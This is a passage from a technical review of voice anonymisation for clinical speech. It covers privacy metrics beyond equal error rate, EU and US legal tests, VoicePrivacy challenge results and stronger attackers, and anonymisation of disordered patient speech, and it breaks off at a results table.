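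This makes an EER of 20% look safe for a patient in a large crowd. It is much less safe if the attacker has several recordings and knows that they share a speaker. Suppose the scores for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the scores of different recordings are independent. The attacker averages each candidate's scores over n recordings, which shrinks the spread by a factor of √n. The new error rate is:

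EER = Φ(−d√n / 2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and d is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations for a single recording. An EER of 20% means d is 1.68. With four recordings, the distance doubles to 3.37 and the EER falls to Φ(−1.68), or 4.6%.

| Recordings of the same patient | EER | False matches among 1,000 candidates | True speaker has the highest score |
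|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | About 200 | 7% |
| 4 | 4.6% | About 46 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.6% | About 6 | 96% |
| 16 | 0.04% | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |

The last column shows how often the attacker is right after dropping the threshold and picking the candidate with the highest score. Even with one recording, this is 7% of the time, or 70 times as often as guessing.

Real recordings of one patient aren't independent. If a patient's accent causes a verifier error once, it will probably do so again, so extra recordings should help an attacker less than the table suggests. Still, a patient who sends in a recording every month for a year has less privacy protection than an EER measured on single recordings implies.

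An EER also averages over people. Suppose an anonymiser hides three quarters of the patients perfectly and leaves the others fully recognisable. At a threshold that accepts a share f of strangers, the verifier recognises every exposed patient and misses a share 1 − f of the hidden ones. The two error rates are equal when

f = 0.75 × (1 − f)

which gives f = 3/7, or 43%. The highest privacy target in the 2026 challenge is an EER of 40%, so this anonymiser would pass. But an attacker who set a strict threshold could name a quarter of the patients without making a mistake.

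In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) argue for measuring attacks at thresholds that allow very few false matches. In their tests, informed attackers were sometimes orders of magnitude more successful at such thresholds than other attackers with similar equal error rates (EERs).

### Measures built for a search

Linkability is the probability that the attacker's best guess is right. The attacker compares a trial recording x with the enrolment recordings of N people, and the attack succeeds if the true speaker i has the highest similarity s:

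s(xᵢ, enrolmentᵢ) > s(xᵢ, enrolmentⱼ) for every other person j

In Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization*, the team applied this to 4,949 volunteers from Common Voice, a public collection of donated speech. The anonymiser was the 2024 baseline that replaces the patient's x-vector with an average from a pool. With one recording per speaker, linkability was:

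| | 20 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 82% | 35% |
| Anonymised speech, informed attacker | 77% | 21% |
| Guessing | 5% | 0.01% |

The equal error rate (EER) stayed between about 10% and 20%. A threshold set at that rate would produce a thousand or more false matches among 10,000 candidates, yet the attacker's first choice was right one time in five. With more recordings per speaker, the informed attacker's linkability rose as high as 96%, while the EER barely changed. The anonymiser tested was weak, so these figures don't apply to stronger ones. Most of the researchers work for Nijta, which sells voice anonymisation.

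Singling out is the risk that an attacker can isolate one person in a dataset, even without learning their name. Vauquier and colleagues give the attacker a rule of the form "the voice is at least this similar to a given speaker vector" and set the threshold so that the rule fits one person in N on average. The attack succeeds if exactly one person fits. A random rule of this kind succeeds surprisingly often:

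N × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)^(N−1) ≈ 37%

Even with a perfect anonymiser, an attacker would isolate someone in 37% of attempts. On original speech with one recording per speaker, the rate ranged from 57% down to 38%, depending on the size of the dataset. With more speech per person, an informed attacker isolated someone in up to 99% of attempts on anonymised data.

Fischer-Hübner and colleagues, reporting on a 2022 seminar of lawyers and engineers, doubted that this notion transfers well to speech. A rule could isolate a recording by a detail that reveals nothing about the person, such as the value of one audio sample. Vauquier and colleagues partly avoid this problem by basing their rules on speaker vectors, though these vectors can also reflect the microphone or the room.

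Similarity rank disclosure expresses the leak in bits. Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues, in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, rank N reference speakers by their similarity to a recording and note the position of the true speaker. After many recordings, they know the probability p that the true speaker lands in a given position, and the disclosure for that position is:

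disclosure = log₂(N × p)

If the true speaker is equally likely to be in any position, p is 1/N and the disclosure is zero. With 40 speakers, identifying the speaker with certainty discloses log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's chance of being right.

Chandra and colleagues applied the measure to systems from the 2024 challenge. The verifier had been trained on each system's output, except in the test on unaltered speech.

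| System | EER | True speaker ranked first of 40 | Average disclosure | Highest disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 4.6% | 57% | 2.19 bits | 4.50 bits |
| Quantised content features plus pitch | 34.3% | 8% | 0.14 bits | 1.60 bits |
| Random mix of kNN-VC and transcription | 40.9% | 5% | 0.03 bits | 0.88 bits |
| A codec system built to keep emotion | 40.8% | 69% | 3.12 bits | 4.79 bits |

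The last two systems have almost the same EER, but the attacker picked the right person 15 times as often from the codec system. The team suspects that this system left the enrolment recordings in the speakers' own voices, so the verifier failed to match them with the protected trial recordings and the EER came out high. Chandra and colleagues pooled the two kinds of recording, so matches between unprotected recordings may account for much of the 69%. The example therefore shows a faulty test more than a fault in the EER itself. The team also warns that a poorly trained attacker would distort the team's own measure. With a verifier trained on original speech, the quantised system's 8% falls to 2.5%, the same as guessing.

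*Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure* (Šterns, Drossos and colleagues, 2026) presents a related measure that gives a figure for each recording. It converts the recording's similarity scores into the attacker's confidence in each candidate. Systems from the 2024 challenge with EERs near 48% still disclosed up to one bit in the worst recordings, which doubles the attacker's chance of success. That is little for one recording, but if the bits from separate recordings added up, ten such recordings would multiply the chance by about a thousand.

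### Patients at greater risk than the average

Fischer-Hübner and colleagues recommend assessing the worst case as well as the average. Where a breach would do serious harm, they suggest taking the people most at risk out of the dataset or protecting them further, which would require the clinic to know who those people are.

*A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* suggests that one can't know in advance how easily attackers could link a speaker's anonymised recordings. The study calculated linkability for each of the 4,949 Common Voice speakers in 18 combinations of two anonymisers, three verifiers, and one, three or five recordings per speaker. With one recording, attackers could almost never link most speakers. With five, they could link most speakers every time, in candidate lists ranging from 21 to 22,024 people.

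For each combination, the study listed the quarter of speakers who were easiest to link. Only five people appeared on all 18 lists, but 4,300, or 87% of speakers, appeared on at least one. Changing the anonymiser or the amount of speech altered the lists more than changing the verifier did. So a clinic that tested its patients' voices against one attacker and withheld the most recognisable would protect patients against that attacker, but perhaps not against another. The speakers were volunteers rather than patients, and a distinctive disorder might make someone more consistently recognisable than these results suggest.

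### The European legal test

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is anonymous if it doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person. According to the regulation's Recital 26, a person is identifiable if anyone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost and time involved, the technology available and how it is developing. A speaker verifier that anyone can download and retrain is probably such a means, but matching voices against a secret police archive would not be for most recipients of the data.

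In 2014, the EU's data protection regulators named three risks to check:

- singling out, where someone can isolate a person's records;
- linkability, where someone can connect two records of the same person;
- inference, where someone can deduce an attribute of the person from the data.

The challenge organisers concede in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) that the EER does not reflect these risks. Vauquier and colleagues designed their two measures to match the first two risks. The French data protection authority formally validated their framework for measuring risk, not any particular anonymiser.

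They left out inference because they considered it highly unrealistic that an attacker would have the table of attributes needed for every candidate. The VoxGuard team, however, recovered gender and accent almost perfectly from anonymised speech. Inference is also awkward for clinical recordings, which keep their clinical markers so that people can infer a diagnosis. Fischer-Hübner and colleagues argue that the law should allow reasonable inferences, since the data would otherwise be useless. A diagnosis threatens anonymity when it is rare enough to help single out the patient.

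In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU Court of Justice considered how anonymity depends on who holds the data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had sent a consultancy people's comments with codes in place of names. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) objected that the board had not told the commenters who would receive their data. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the Court endorsed a relative approach, in which the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another.

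But the Court still held that the SRB had to name the recipient, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone from the comments. As the EDPB explains in its draft guidelines, the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and at that moment the comments were personal data for the SRB. By the same logic, a clinic should tell patients when it records them that it will share their speech with a research institute, even if the institute will be unable to recognise anyone.

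Under the EDPB's guidelines, if the institute analyses the recordings on the clinic's behalf, the clinic's perspective applies to both, so the recordings remain personal data for the institute too. The guidelines also say that a clinic publishing recordings has to consider everyone likely to obtain them. In an earlier case about an EU press release, the Court took into account investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average reader. For speech on a public website, the comparable person would be an informed attacker, someone able to train a verifier.

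### Where the EU rules stand in late 2026

The EDPB's draft replaces the three risks from 2014 with three criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. An organisation can apply them based on what each recipient is actually able to do, or take a simpler approach that ignores differences between recipients and so may be stricter than the law requires. Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, and data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the organisation then has to investigate further, for example by testing whether someone could use an isolated record to single out a person.

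The EDPB warns that attacks generally succeed more often on detailed records about individuals. Speech is clearly in that category. The EDPB also recommends that organisations periodically reassess the risk in data they have anonymised.

Consultation on the draft was open until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), and the final version will replace the 2014 opinion. The French validation of Vauquier and colleagues' measures is based on that opinion, so the measures may need to be reassessed once the new criteria are final.

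Lawmakers are also discussing the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Millendorf, in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, reports that the package would add three sentences to the definition. Broadly, information would not be personal for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if someone else has such means.

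Member state governments did not accept this. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation instead. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. The Court's ruling continues to apply even if the definition stays the same, so the outcome may matter less for a clinic than whether its recipients can identify the patients in practice.

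### Voice prints under HIPAA

The Privacy Rule under the US law HIPAA lists voice prints among its 18 identifiers but doesn't define the term. On a narrow reading, a voice print is a stored template such as a speaker vector, and a clinic could share recordings as long as it had deleted the vectors. But anyone can compute a vector from a recording in seconds, and the list also covers any other unique identifying characteristic. The narrow reading is therefore risky, and the Bridge2AI team's decision to leave audio out of its release looks prudent.

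If an informed attacker can still match an anonymised recording to the patient, the clinic has only a weak argument that removing the patient's timbre also removed the voice print.

Expert determination, the other route, suits voice better. The expert must find that the risk of an "anticipated recipient" identifying someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, is very small, and must document the methods and results behind that finding. As in Europe, the answer therefore depends on who receives the recordings. An expert might approve release to one university under a contract that forbids re-identification, but reject public download of the same recordings.

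The US Department of Health and Human Services sets no number for "very small". The expert would learn little from an EER alone, and more from the linkability of the recordings for an informed attacker, calculated with a realistic number of candidates and as many recordings per patient as the dataset contains. Some experts set an expiry date on their findings because technology changes. This has limited effect for speech, since the clinic can refuse to share new recordings after that date but can't recall the copies that other people already have.

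## How anonymisers fared in the VoicePrivacy challenges

The VoicePrivacy challenges show how quickly a finding of "very small" risk can go out of date. In 2024, six anonymisers reached the organisers' highest privacy target, an equal error rate (EER) of at least 40% against an informed attacker. About a year later, researchers attacked four of the six with better speaker verifiers and reduced the EER to below 30% for all four.

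### The 2020 and 2022 editions

In the first challenge, in 2020, teams had to hide the speaker's identity while keeping the speech natural and easy to understand. The organisers tested each anonymiser against ignorant, lazy-informed and informed attackers, and had people listen to the results. Most teams made small changes to the x-vector baseline, according to Tomashenko and colleagues' overview of the series. Others used signal processing to alter the resonances, pitch or speed of the voice.

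In 2022 the organisers kept only the informed attacker and required the pitch curve of the anonymised speech to correlate with the original at more than 0.3. Teams now redesigned every part of the baseline, including the content features and the pitch. *The VoicePrivacy 2022 challenge* (2024) concluded that voice conversion kept speech more useful, while a speech recogniser combined with a synthesiser gave more privacy. The 2024 results followed the same pattern.

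### The 2024 challenge

Thirteen teams submitted 36 anonymisers in 2024, more than double the previous participation. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a review, attributes the increase to a simpler challenge design. The organisers dropped the listening tests and the pitch correlation, which they no longer considered informative or reliable enough, and judged every anonymiser on three numbers.

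The first number was the EER. Each team ran its anonymiser over recordings by 921 audiobook readers, and the organisers trained an ECAPA-TDNN speaker verifier on the output. They then tested the verifier on other readers, calculated the EER separately for women and men, and averaged the two.

The organisers measured the word error rate with a speech recogniser trained on unaltered audiobooks. In 2022 they had trained the recogniser on anonymised speech, which is an easier test.

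For emotion, the organisers used about 12 hours of conversations between pairs of actors. A program sorted each recording into one of four emotions, and the organisers calculated its average success:

emotion recall = (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄) / 4

R₁ to R₄ are the shares of neutral, sad, angry and happy recordings that the program labelled correctly. A program that called every recording happy would score (0 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 25%, the same as guessing at random, even if most of the recordings were happy.

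The organisers set minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Within each band they ranked the anonymisers separately by word error rate and emotion recall, so a team could aim for strong privacy or for better preservation of words or emotion. Twenty-one of the 36 submissions had an EER of at least 20%, 15 at least 30%, and six at least 40%. The table gives some results from Tomashenko and colleagues' overview.

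| Anonymiser | EER | Word error rate | Emotion recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original speech) | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71.1% |
| McAdams method | 4.5% | 10.0% | 53.5% |
| x-vector average from a pool | 6.1% | 2.9% | 42.8% |
| kNN-VC | 6.9% | 3.1% | 56.7% |
| Codec language model | 30.3% | 5.9% | 42.8% |
| Quantised content features plus pitch | 34.3% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| Blended WavLM frames plus emotion features | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61.0% |
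| Codec system built to keep emotion | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
| Random mix of kNN-VC and transcription | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47.1% |
| Transcribe-and-resynthesise | 49.5% | 3.8% | 30.6% |

Transcribing and resynthesising speech hid the speaker almost perfectly and kept more than 96% of the words, but removed nearly all the emotion. Another team tried to fix this by giving the synthesiser information about the speaker's original pitch, combined with typical patterns for each emotion. Their system had an EER of 46.3% and an emotion recall of only 29.4%, so the extra information didn't help.

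The codec system appears to be a much better compromise, with an EER of 40.4% and emotion recall ten points below the original. But its team broke the rule that teams must anonymise the verifier's training recordings with the same random choice of pseudo-speakers as the test recordings. Breaking this rule weakens the attacker, so the EER may overstate the protection.

Among the six systems with an EER above 40%, the best emotion recall within the rules was 47.1%, from Li Xinyuan and colleagues' random mix of kNN-VC and transcription. The system that borrows a voice from a clip with the same emotion reached 49.0%, but its emotion recogniser had been trained on the same collection of recordings that the organisers used for the test. When the team later replaced the recogniser with a permitted one, the EER was 42.8% and the emotion recall 50.1%, so breaking the rule had made little difference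 to the results.

For a clinic that could accept an EER of about 35%, the system that blends WavLM frames produced the most useful speech within the rules. For each recording, it picks four speakers at random from a pool, takes 50 clips of each, and sorts their frames into 2,000 clusters. It then builds an artificial voice by mixing the four frames nearest to each cluster's centre, using random weights. A separate network carries over the emotion of the original. The word error rate on the system's output was half a percentage point higher than on unaltered speech, and its emotion recall matched the codec system's.

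Emotion recall was the challenge's closest test of a clinical marker, and anonymisers preserved sadness worst. After transcription and resynthesis, the emotion recognition program identified almost none of the sad recordings. Sad speech is often quiet, slow and flat, and a synthesiser that generates its own intonation may not reproduce those qualities. They also matter in depression and Parkinson's disease. Clinics should therefore check recall for each emotion, because the average can look acceptable even when sadness is lost.

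#### How much a few points mean

The averages also don't show how results differed between women and men. On unaltered speech, the verifier had an EER of 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men. With the McAdams method the figures were 7.5% and 1.6%, so the men were still very easy to recognise. One codec system and one voice converter had similar average EERs, 27% and 30%, but the codec system had 34% for women and 20% for men, while the converter had 24% and 37%. A clinic whose patients are mostly men would therefore have reason to prefer the converter.

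Even these separate figures are uncertain, because only 16 women and 13 men in the test data had named enrolment recordings. The codec system with the 20% figure for men had an EER of 41% on the development data, which came from a second set of readers. Two systems with the same average EER on one set of readers could easily differ by ten points on another. The gap between 40.4% and 41.3% in the table is therefore too small to show which anonymiser is safer, but the gap between kNN-VC and transcription is far too large to be chance.

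### The Attacker Challenge

All the 2024 EERs came from one verifier design, trained from scratch with fixed settings. The organisers knew a real attacker could do better, and in late 2024 they reversed the contest. In the Attacker Challenge plan, they said they wanted the strongest possible attacker against each anonymiser, since real attackers can use any clue they find.

*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) summarises 55 sets of results from eleven teams' attacks on seven anonymisers. Three were baselines: the codec language model, the quantised content features plus pitch, and a system that transcribes the speech sounds but copies their timing. The other four were entries with EERs above 40%. The best attackers cut the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of its original value, depending on the anonymiser.

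#### How the winners built their attackers

One team won against six of the seven anonymisers. It began with a verifier that had already learned to recognise speakers from unaltered speech, and adapted it to anonymised speech with a technique called LoRA. In LoRA, developers freeze each table of weights W in the network and train only two thin tables, A and B, whose product they add to it:

adapted weights = W + A × B

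A 500 × 500 matrix W holds 250,000 numbers, while A (500 × 8) and B (8 × 500) hold 8,000 between them. The verifier can learn how an anonymiser changes a voice without losing what it has already learned about how people differ. This is a big advantage when the traces of the speaker are faint and the training data contain only 921 readers.

A different team did best against the random mix of kNN-VC and transcription. Its attacker, described in *Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference* (2024), reduced the EER by 14.7 points, to about 26%. The team used a mixture of datasets to train the part of the verifier that computes speaker vectors, and anonymised speech to train the part that compares them. It also hid random patches of the spectrograms during training, a standard way to stop a network from relying on any single cue. Removing either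 improvement to the verifier weakened the attack, and removing the improved comparison weakened it more. The team could not use this attacker on the codec system that broke the rules, because the anonymised recordings in that system's data did not match one another.

Other teams adapted different pretrained networks. One team used an anonymiser, kNN-VC, in its attack. It ran the speech through kNN-VC before comparing voices, presumably to even out the differences between pseudo-speakers.

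#### The new ranking

After the challenge, a group at the French telecoms company Orange and the research school Eurecom built even stronger attackers. Their verifiers, described in Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, use WavLM, the large pretrained speech network that also supplies the frames for kNN-VC. The table compares the official 2024 EERs with the lowest EER these verifiers reached after training on each anonymiser's output.

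| Anonymiser | EER, 2024 verifier | EER, Bakari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of sounds with copied timing (baseline) | 27.3% | 17.4% |
| Codec language model (baseline) | 30.3% | 14.5% |
| Quantised content features plus pitch (baseline) | 34.3% | 22.5% |
| Codec system built to keep emotion | 40.4% | 29.2% |
| Random mix of kNN-VC and transcription | 41.3% | 22.8% |
| Quantised features, voice matched to emotion | 42.1% | 24.1% |
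| Quantised features with smoothed pitch | 42.8% | 23.9% |

The ranking changed as well as the scores. The codec language model fell from sixth place to last. The random mix had been seven points ahead of the quantised baseline but ended up level with it. So did the version of that baseline with smoothed pitch, which means smoothing had mainly helped against the old verifier.

In their own tests, Li Xinyuan and colleagues measured an EER of 41% for the random mix, not the 24% expected from simple averaging, and attributed the extra protection to poisoned training data. Bakari and colleagues' ordinary ECAPA-TDNN verifiers also had EERs of 41% or more against the mix, even after pretraining on over a million celebrity clips. The WavLM verifiers, however, reached 22.8%, close to the simple average. The extra protection therefore seems to have depended on a weakness of one kind of network.

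Part of the original overestimate came from poor training of the organisers' verifier. Bakari and colleagues noticed that it did not finish learning under the official settings, so they lowered the learning rate and doubled the number of passes through the data. With those changes and the celebrity clips, the codec language model's EER fell from 30.3% to 27.1% against the same verifier design. The official recipe also gave unstable results. For the system with smoothed pitch, the EER was 42.8% when the organisers ran the recipe and 33.2% when Bakari and colleagues did.

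Tomashenko and colleagues are inconsistent about how much protection remains. In their 2025 summary of the Attacker Challenge, they put the best anonymisers above 25%. In their 2026 overview, they write in the discussion that all seven stayed above 20%, but in the conclusion that the top four fell below 20%. Bakari and colleagues' figures suggest that most of the top four were in the low twenties.

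Nobody attacked transcribe-and-resynthesise or the system that blends WavLM frames in these tests. The 49.5% for transcription is probably still about right for the voice itself, because text carries so little of it. The 34.5% for the blended frames is less reliable, because that system keeps the emotion and takes its frames from the same network that the best attackers use.

### What the attackers learned to use

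#### Speaking style

Bakari and colleagues studied which clues to a speaker's identity remain once timbre is removed. They converted more than a million celebrity speech clips, each into one of 99 other voices chosen at random, and trained verifiers to tell the original speakers apart. Their converter preserves the exact timing of the input, so the rhythm of the speech stays the same. A verifier trained on these clips can't rely on timbre and has to learn rhythm, melody, accent and speaking style.

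On unaltered audiobook recordings, a WavLM verifier trained this way had an equal error rate (EER) of 7.8%, compared with 0.4% for one trained on the celebrities' real voices. So style alone was a much weaker clue than the whole voice, but still good enough to match most recordings.

The advantage reversed on anonymised speech. Before either verifier was trained on the codec language model's output, the one trained on real voices had an EER of 44.5% against it, and the one trained on style had 32.0%. After the team trained both on that output, they did about equally well, at 14.5% and 14.8%. An informed attacker's verifier seems to learn the same clues without first being trained on style. Some of the speakers' timbre may have survived the conversion, so the team can't be certain that the verifiers used only style.

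Against the codec system that broke the rules, a verifier that had learned speaking style from converted audiobooks, and had never encountered the system's output, had an EER of 14.4%. The best verifier trained on that output had an EER of 29.2%. Training on an anonymiser's output should help an attacker, but here it did the opposite, most likely because the team had not anonymised its training recordings in the same way as the test recordings. Chandra and colleagues had also suspected a fault in the test of this system. Bakari and colleagues suggest that it hides speaking style unusually well, but the 14.4% is evidence against that. Whatever the cause, the system that had looked like the best compromise of 2024 protected speakers far less than its 40.4% implied.

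#### The lengths of sounds

The baseline that transcribes speech as a sequence of sounds copies each sound's length from the original recording. *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* presents an attack that turns those lengths into a speaker vector.

The attack takes account of each sound's context because neighbouring sounds affect its length. English speakers, for example, usually hold the vowel in "bad" longer than the one in "bat", but some exaggerate the difference more than others. Measuring the vowel separately in each context would preserve this habit, which an average would blur. In their overview, Tomashenko and colleagues list this type of duration feature among the clues that effectively reveal speakers after anonymisation.

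#### The words, and the choice of test texts

An attacker may not need audio to identify a speaker. One team in the Attacker Challenge trained its system only on text, although the organisers marked the entry as breaking the rules because the team had not declared a language model that it used. *VoxATtack* (Aloradi, Gaznepoglu and colleagues, 2025) uses both the anonymised voice and the words, which an anonymiser is supposed to leave intact.

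Words are a useful clue in this test because the volunteers chose which audiobooks to record, and recordings from one book share characters' names, subjects and an author's style. If the attacker's recording of a known speaker and the anonymised recording come from the same novel, a recurring name may link them without any clue from the voice. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* found that even the mix of speech sounds in the audiobooks gives clues about the reader.

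Part of the leak that the challenges measure therefore comes from the test texts, and no voice anonymiser could remove it without changing the words. This part disappears when every patient at a clinic reads the same passage, so the published EERs may understate how well an anonymiser would hide those patients.

Better verifiers showed that anonymisers protected speakers less than the 2024 figures implied, but some of what those verifiers found came from clues in the texts, not from the voice. Nobody has yet measured how much of the drop from above 40% to the low twenties is due to the voice and how much to the texts.

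### The 2026 challenge

Miao and colleagues describe the stronger attacker that the organisers built into the rules for the 2026 edition. Its verifier, DAST, is named for its two streams. One stream uses WavLM, which was trained on 94,000 hours of unlabelled speech. The other uses the energy of the sound in each frequency band, the only input to the 2024 verifier. The network merges the two streams before it condenses the recording into a speaker vector.

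Training takes place in stages:

1. WavLM learns about speech in general.
2. The whole verifier trains on about 9,000 hours of speech that other people's voice converters have produced, with labels for the original speakers.
3. Each team fine-tunes the verifier on the output of its own anonymiser.

The converted speech comes from the Source Speaker Tracing Challenge, a 2024 contest with six teams. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, teams had to decide whether two converted recordings came from the same original speaker. The organisers used several converters, including kNN-VC, on recordings of 1,172 audiobook readers, with celebrities as the target voices. Most current anonymisers are voice converters, and an attacker who has practised on several converters has an advantage against a new one, particularly if it works in a similar way.

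The plan gives results for four baselines from 2024. The table shows them next to the 2024 figures.

| Anonymiser | EER, 2024 | EER, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original speech) | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| McAdams method | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Codec language model | 30.3% | 14.3% |
| Transcript of sounds with copied timing | 27.3% | 16.9% |
| Quantised content features plus pitch | 34.3% | 21.3% |

The McAdams method gives practically no protection from an informed attacker who can train a speaker verifier. On the development data, its equal error rate (EER) was 7.0%, slightly lower than the 7.3% for unaltered speech. It also raised the word error rate from 1.8% to 10.0%. A clinic might have other reasons to use it, such as making a voice less familiar to a colleague who overhears it.

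The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the 2026 edition also compares women with men. That roughly doubled the different-speaker pairs, from 20,653 to 40,807, while the same-speaker pairs stayed at 997. If an anonymiser leaves traces of the speaker's gender, the attacker can easily reject many of the added pairs, so false matches become rarer and the EER falls even if the verifier is no better at telling two women apart. The organisers also now calculate one EER for everyone instead of averaging separate figures for women and men.

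The added pairs probably explain little of the drop, though. Bakari and colleagues tested the same three neural baselines on the 2024 pairs and got EERs of 14.5%, 17.4% and 22.5%, all within about a point of the 2026 figures. The two groups used different training data and got nearly the same result, which makes it more likely that the leak is real and not a quirk of one attacker. Both relied on WavLM, however, so an attacker built on a different network might reach a lower EER.

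#### Four languages

The second track of the 2026 challenge requires a single anonymiser to handle French, Spanish, English and German. One of its baselines transcribes the words with Whisper, then uses a synthesiser to generate new timing, pitch and loudness. It hides speakers well on average, with one odd exception.

| Language | EER, original speech | EER, anonymised | Word error rate, original | Word error rate, anonymised |
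|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 7.5% | 46.5% | 5.7% | 22.5% |
| Spanish | 4.9% | 45.7% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
| German | 11.4% | 47.3% | 5.9% | 31.3% |
| English | 4.8% | 22.7% | 6.3% | 13.6% |

The attacker did little better than chance in French, Spanish and German, but not in English. Since the synthesiser receives little from the original speaker except the transcript, the attacker probably identified English speakers by their words. Its verifier was pretrained on converted recordings of English audiobooks, which may have made it sensitive to English wording and pronunciation. If so, the error rates in the other three languages could fall once someone trains an attacker on as much converted speech in those languages. The plan doesn't discuss the difference, and other explanations are possible.

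Word error rates measured in English may not hold for clinics that work in other languages. In German, the baseline got nearly a third of the words wrong, so a transcript-based system that keeps 96% of the words in English audiobooks may be unusable for German-speaking patients.

Another multilingual baseline, which replaces the speaker vector and keeps the original pitch, had an average EER of 2.4%, compared with 5.5% for unaltered speech, so the attacker matched anonymised speakers more easily than the originals. Perhaps the replacement voice depended on the original one, so that each speaker's recordings sounded alike, as happens when an anonymiser always picks the farthest vectors from a pool.

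#### Results still to come

Teams had until 30 June 2026 to submit results, which were to be presented at a workshop alongside the Interspeech conference in Sydney. The organisers do not appear to have published a final ranking by early December. The baseline figures show how strong the new attacker is, but not how well the newest anonymisers resist it.

Some researchers still report EERs from the 2024 test. *DP-VOXLET* (August 2026) presents an anonymiser with a mathematical privacy guarantee. Its EERs ranged from 34.0% to 41.2%, depending on the setting, and the paper compares the top figure with the six best entries of 2024. The comparison is fair in that all the systems were tested against the same verifier. But the EERs of four of those six entries later fell by more than ten points against better attackers, and *DP-VOXLET*'s may too. Its privacy guarantee would still hold for whatever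 part of the recording it covers.

An anonymiser with an EER of 21% against the 2026 verifier can therefore protect identity better than one with an EER of 30% against the 2024 verifier, as the quantised baseline and the codec language model show.

### Speech that the challenges left out

All the privacy tests so far have used clean recordings of people reading aloud, nearly always in English. Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge that the main test collection contains no spontaneous speech, children's speech or pathological speech, and few strong accents. They recommend testing whether anonymisers protect people with speech disorders as well as they protect everyone else.

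This gap affects all three numbers for patients. A verifier trained on healthy readers might fail to recognise a disordered voice, or it might use the disorder to identify the speaker. Recognisers make more mistakes on slurred speech even before anonymisation, so a transcript-based system that loses 4% of a healthy reader's words could lose far more of a patient's. The emotion test used ten actors performing four emotions, and an anonymiser that preserves an actor's anger may or may not preserve a tremor.

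The challenges have not systematically tested how anonymisers handle noise. A patient recording at home may have a television on, a cheap microphone and a phone app that compresses the sound. Tomashenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which anonymising noisy, spontaneous celebrity speech distorted the words.

In the 2020 and 2022 editions, people judged how natural and intelligible the speech was and whether two recordings had the same speaker, but the 2024 edition had no listening test. Automatic scores are an imperfect substitute, because the 2022 results showed that speech with a lower word error rate isn't always easier for people to understand. For 2026, the organisers plan to run listening tests on the submitted recordings after the ranking. However, ordinary listeners can't tell whether a clinician would still hear breathiness or a strained voice.

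The challenges also test one anonymised recording at a time, while a clinic may hold dozens per patient. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* tested up to five recordings per speaker and found the baseline that copies timing easier to attack than the quantised one, which matches the challenge rankings.

None of the editions has tested a conversation between two people. In a consultation, the doctor and patient take turns and sometimes talk over each other. An anonymiser built for single speakers can't identify whose voice to replace, so it might give both people the same new voice or switch the patient's voice mid-sentence. Tomashenko and colleagues say that current methods don't apply directly to such recordings. Some of the organisers have begun to work on anonymising one chosen speaker among several people talking at once, which a clinic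 would need to hide the patient's identity while leaving the doctor's speech unchanged.

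## Whether voice and articulation disorders survive anonymisation

The largest test of anonymisers on patients, whom the challenges left out, comes from Germany. *Addressing challenges in speaker anonymization to maintain utility while ensuring privacy* (Tayebi Arasteh, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2024) anonymised 191 hours of speech from 2,742 people, then measured how well a speaker verifier still recognised them and how well a detector still told patients from healthy people.

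The recordings come from the same clinical collection as the team's 2023 study of speaker verifiers. They cover 355 adults with dysarthria, 542 with dysglossia, 78 with dysphonia and 468 young people with a cleft lip and palate. The controls were 81 healthy adults and 1,266 healthy children and teenagers. (These groups add up to 2,790, a difference the paper doesn't explain.)

The team compared two anonymisers. The first was the McAdams method, with α drawn at random between 0.75 and 0.90, a milder range than the 0.5 to 0.9 used in the challenges. The second shifted the pitch by roughly one semitone, or 6%, and rebuilt the sound with HiFi-GAN, a vocoder trained on 585 hours of healthy English speech. As a control, the team also ran the recordings through the vocoder without changing the pitch.

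### How well the speakers were hidden

| EER | Dysarthria | Dysglossia | Dysphonia | Cleft lip and palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| Vocoder only | 7.5% | 11.4% | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Pitch shift and vocoder | 30.7% | 31.5% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
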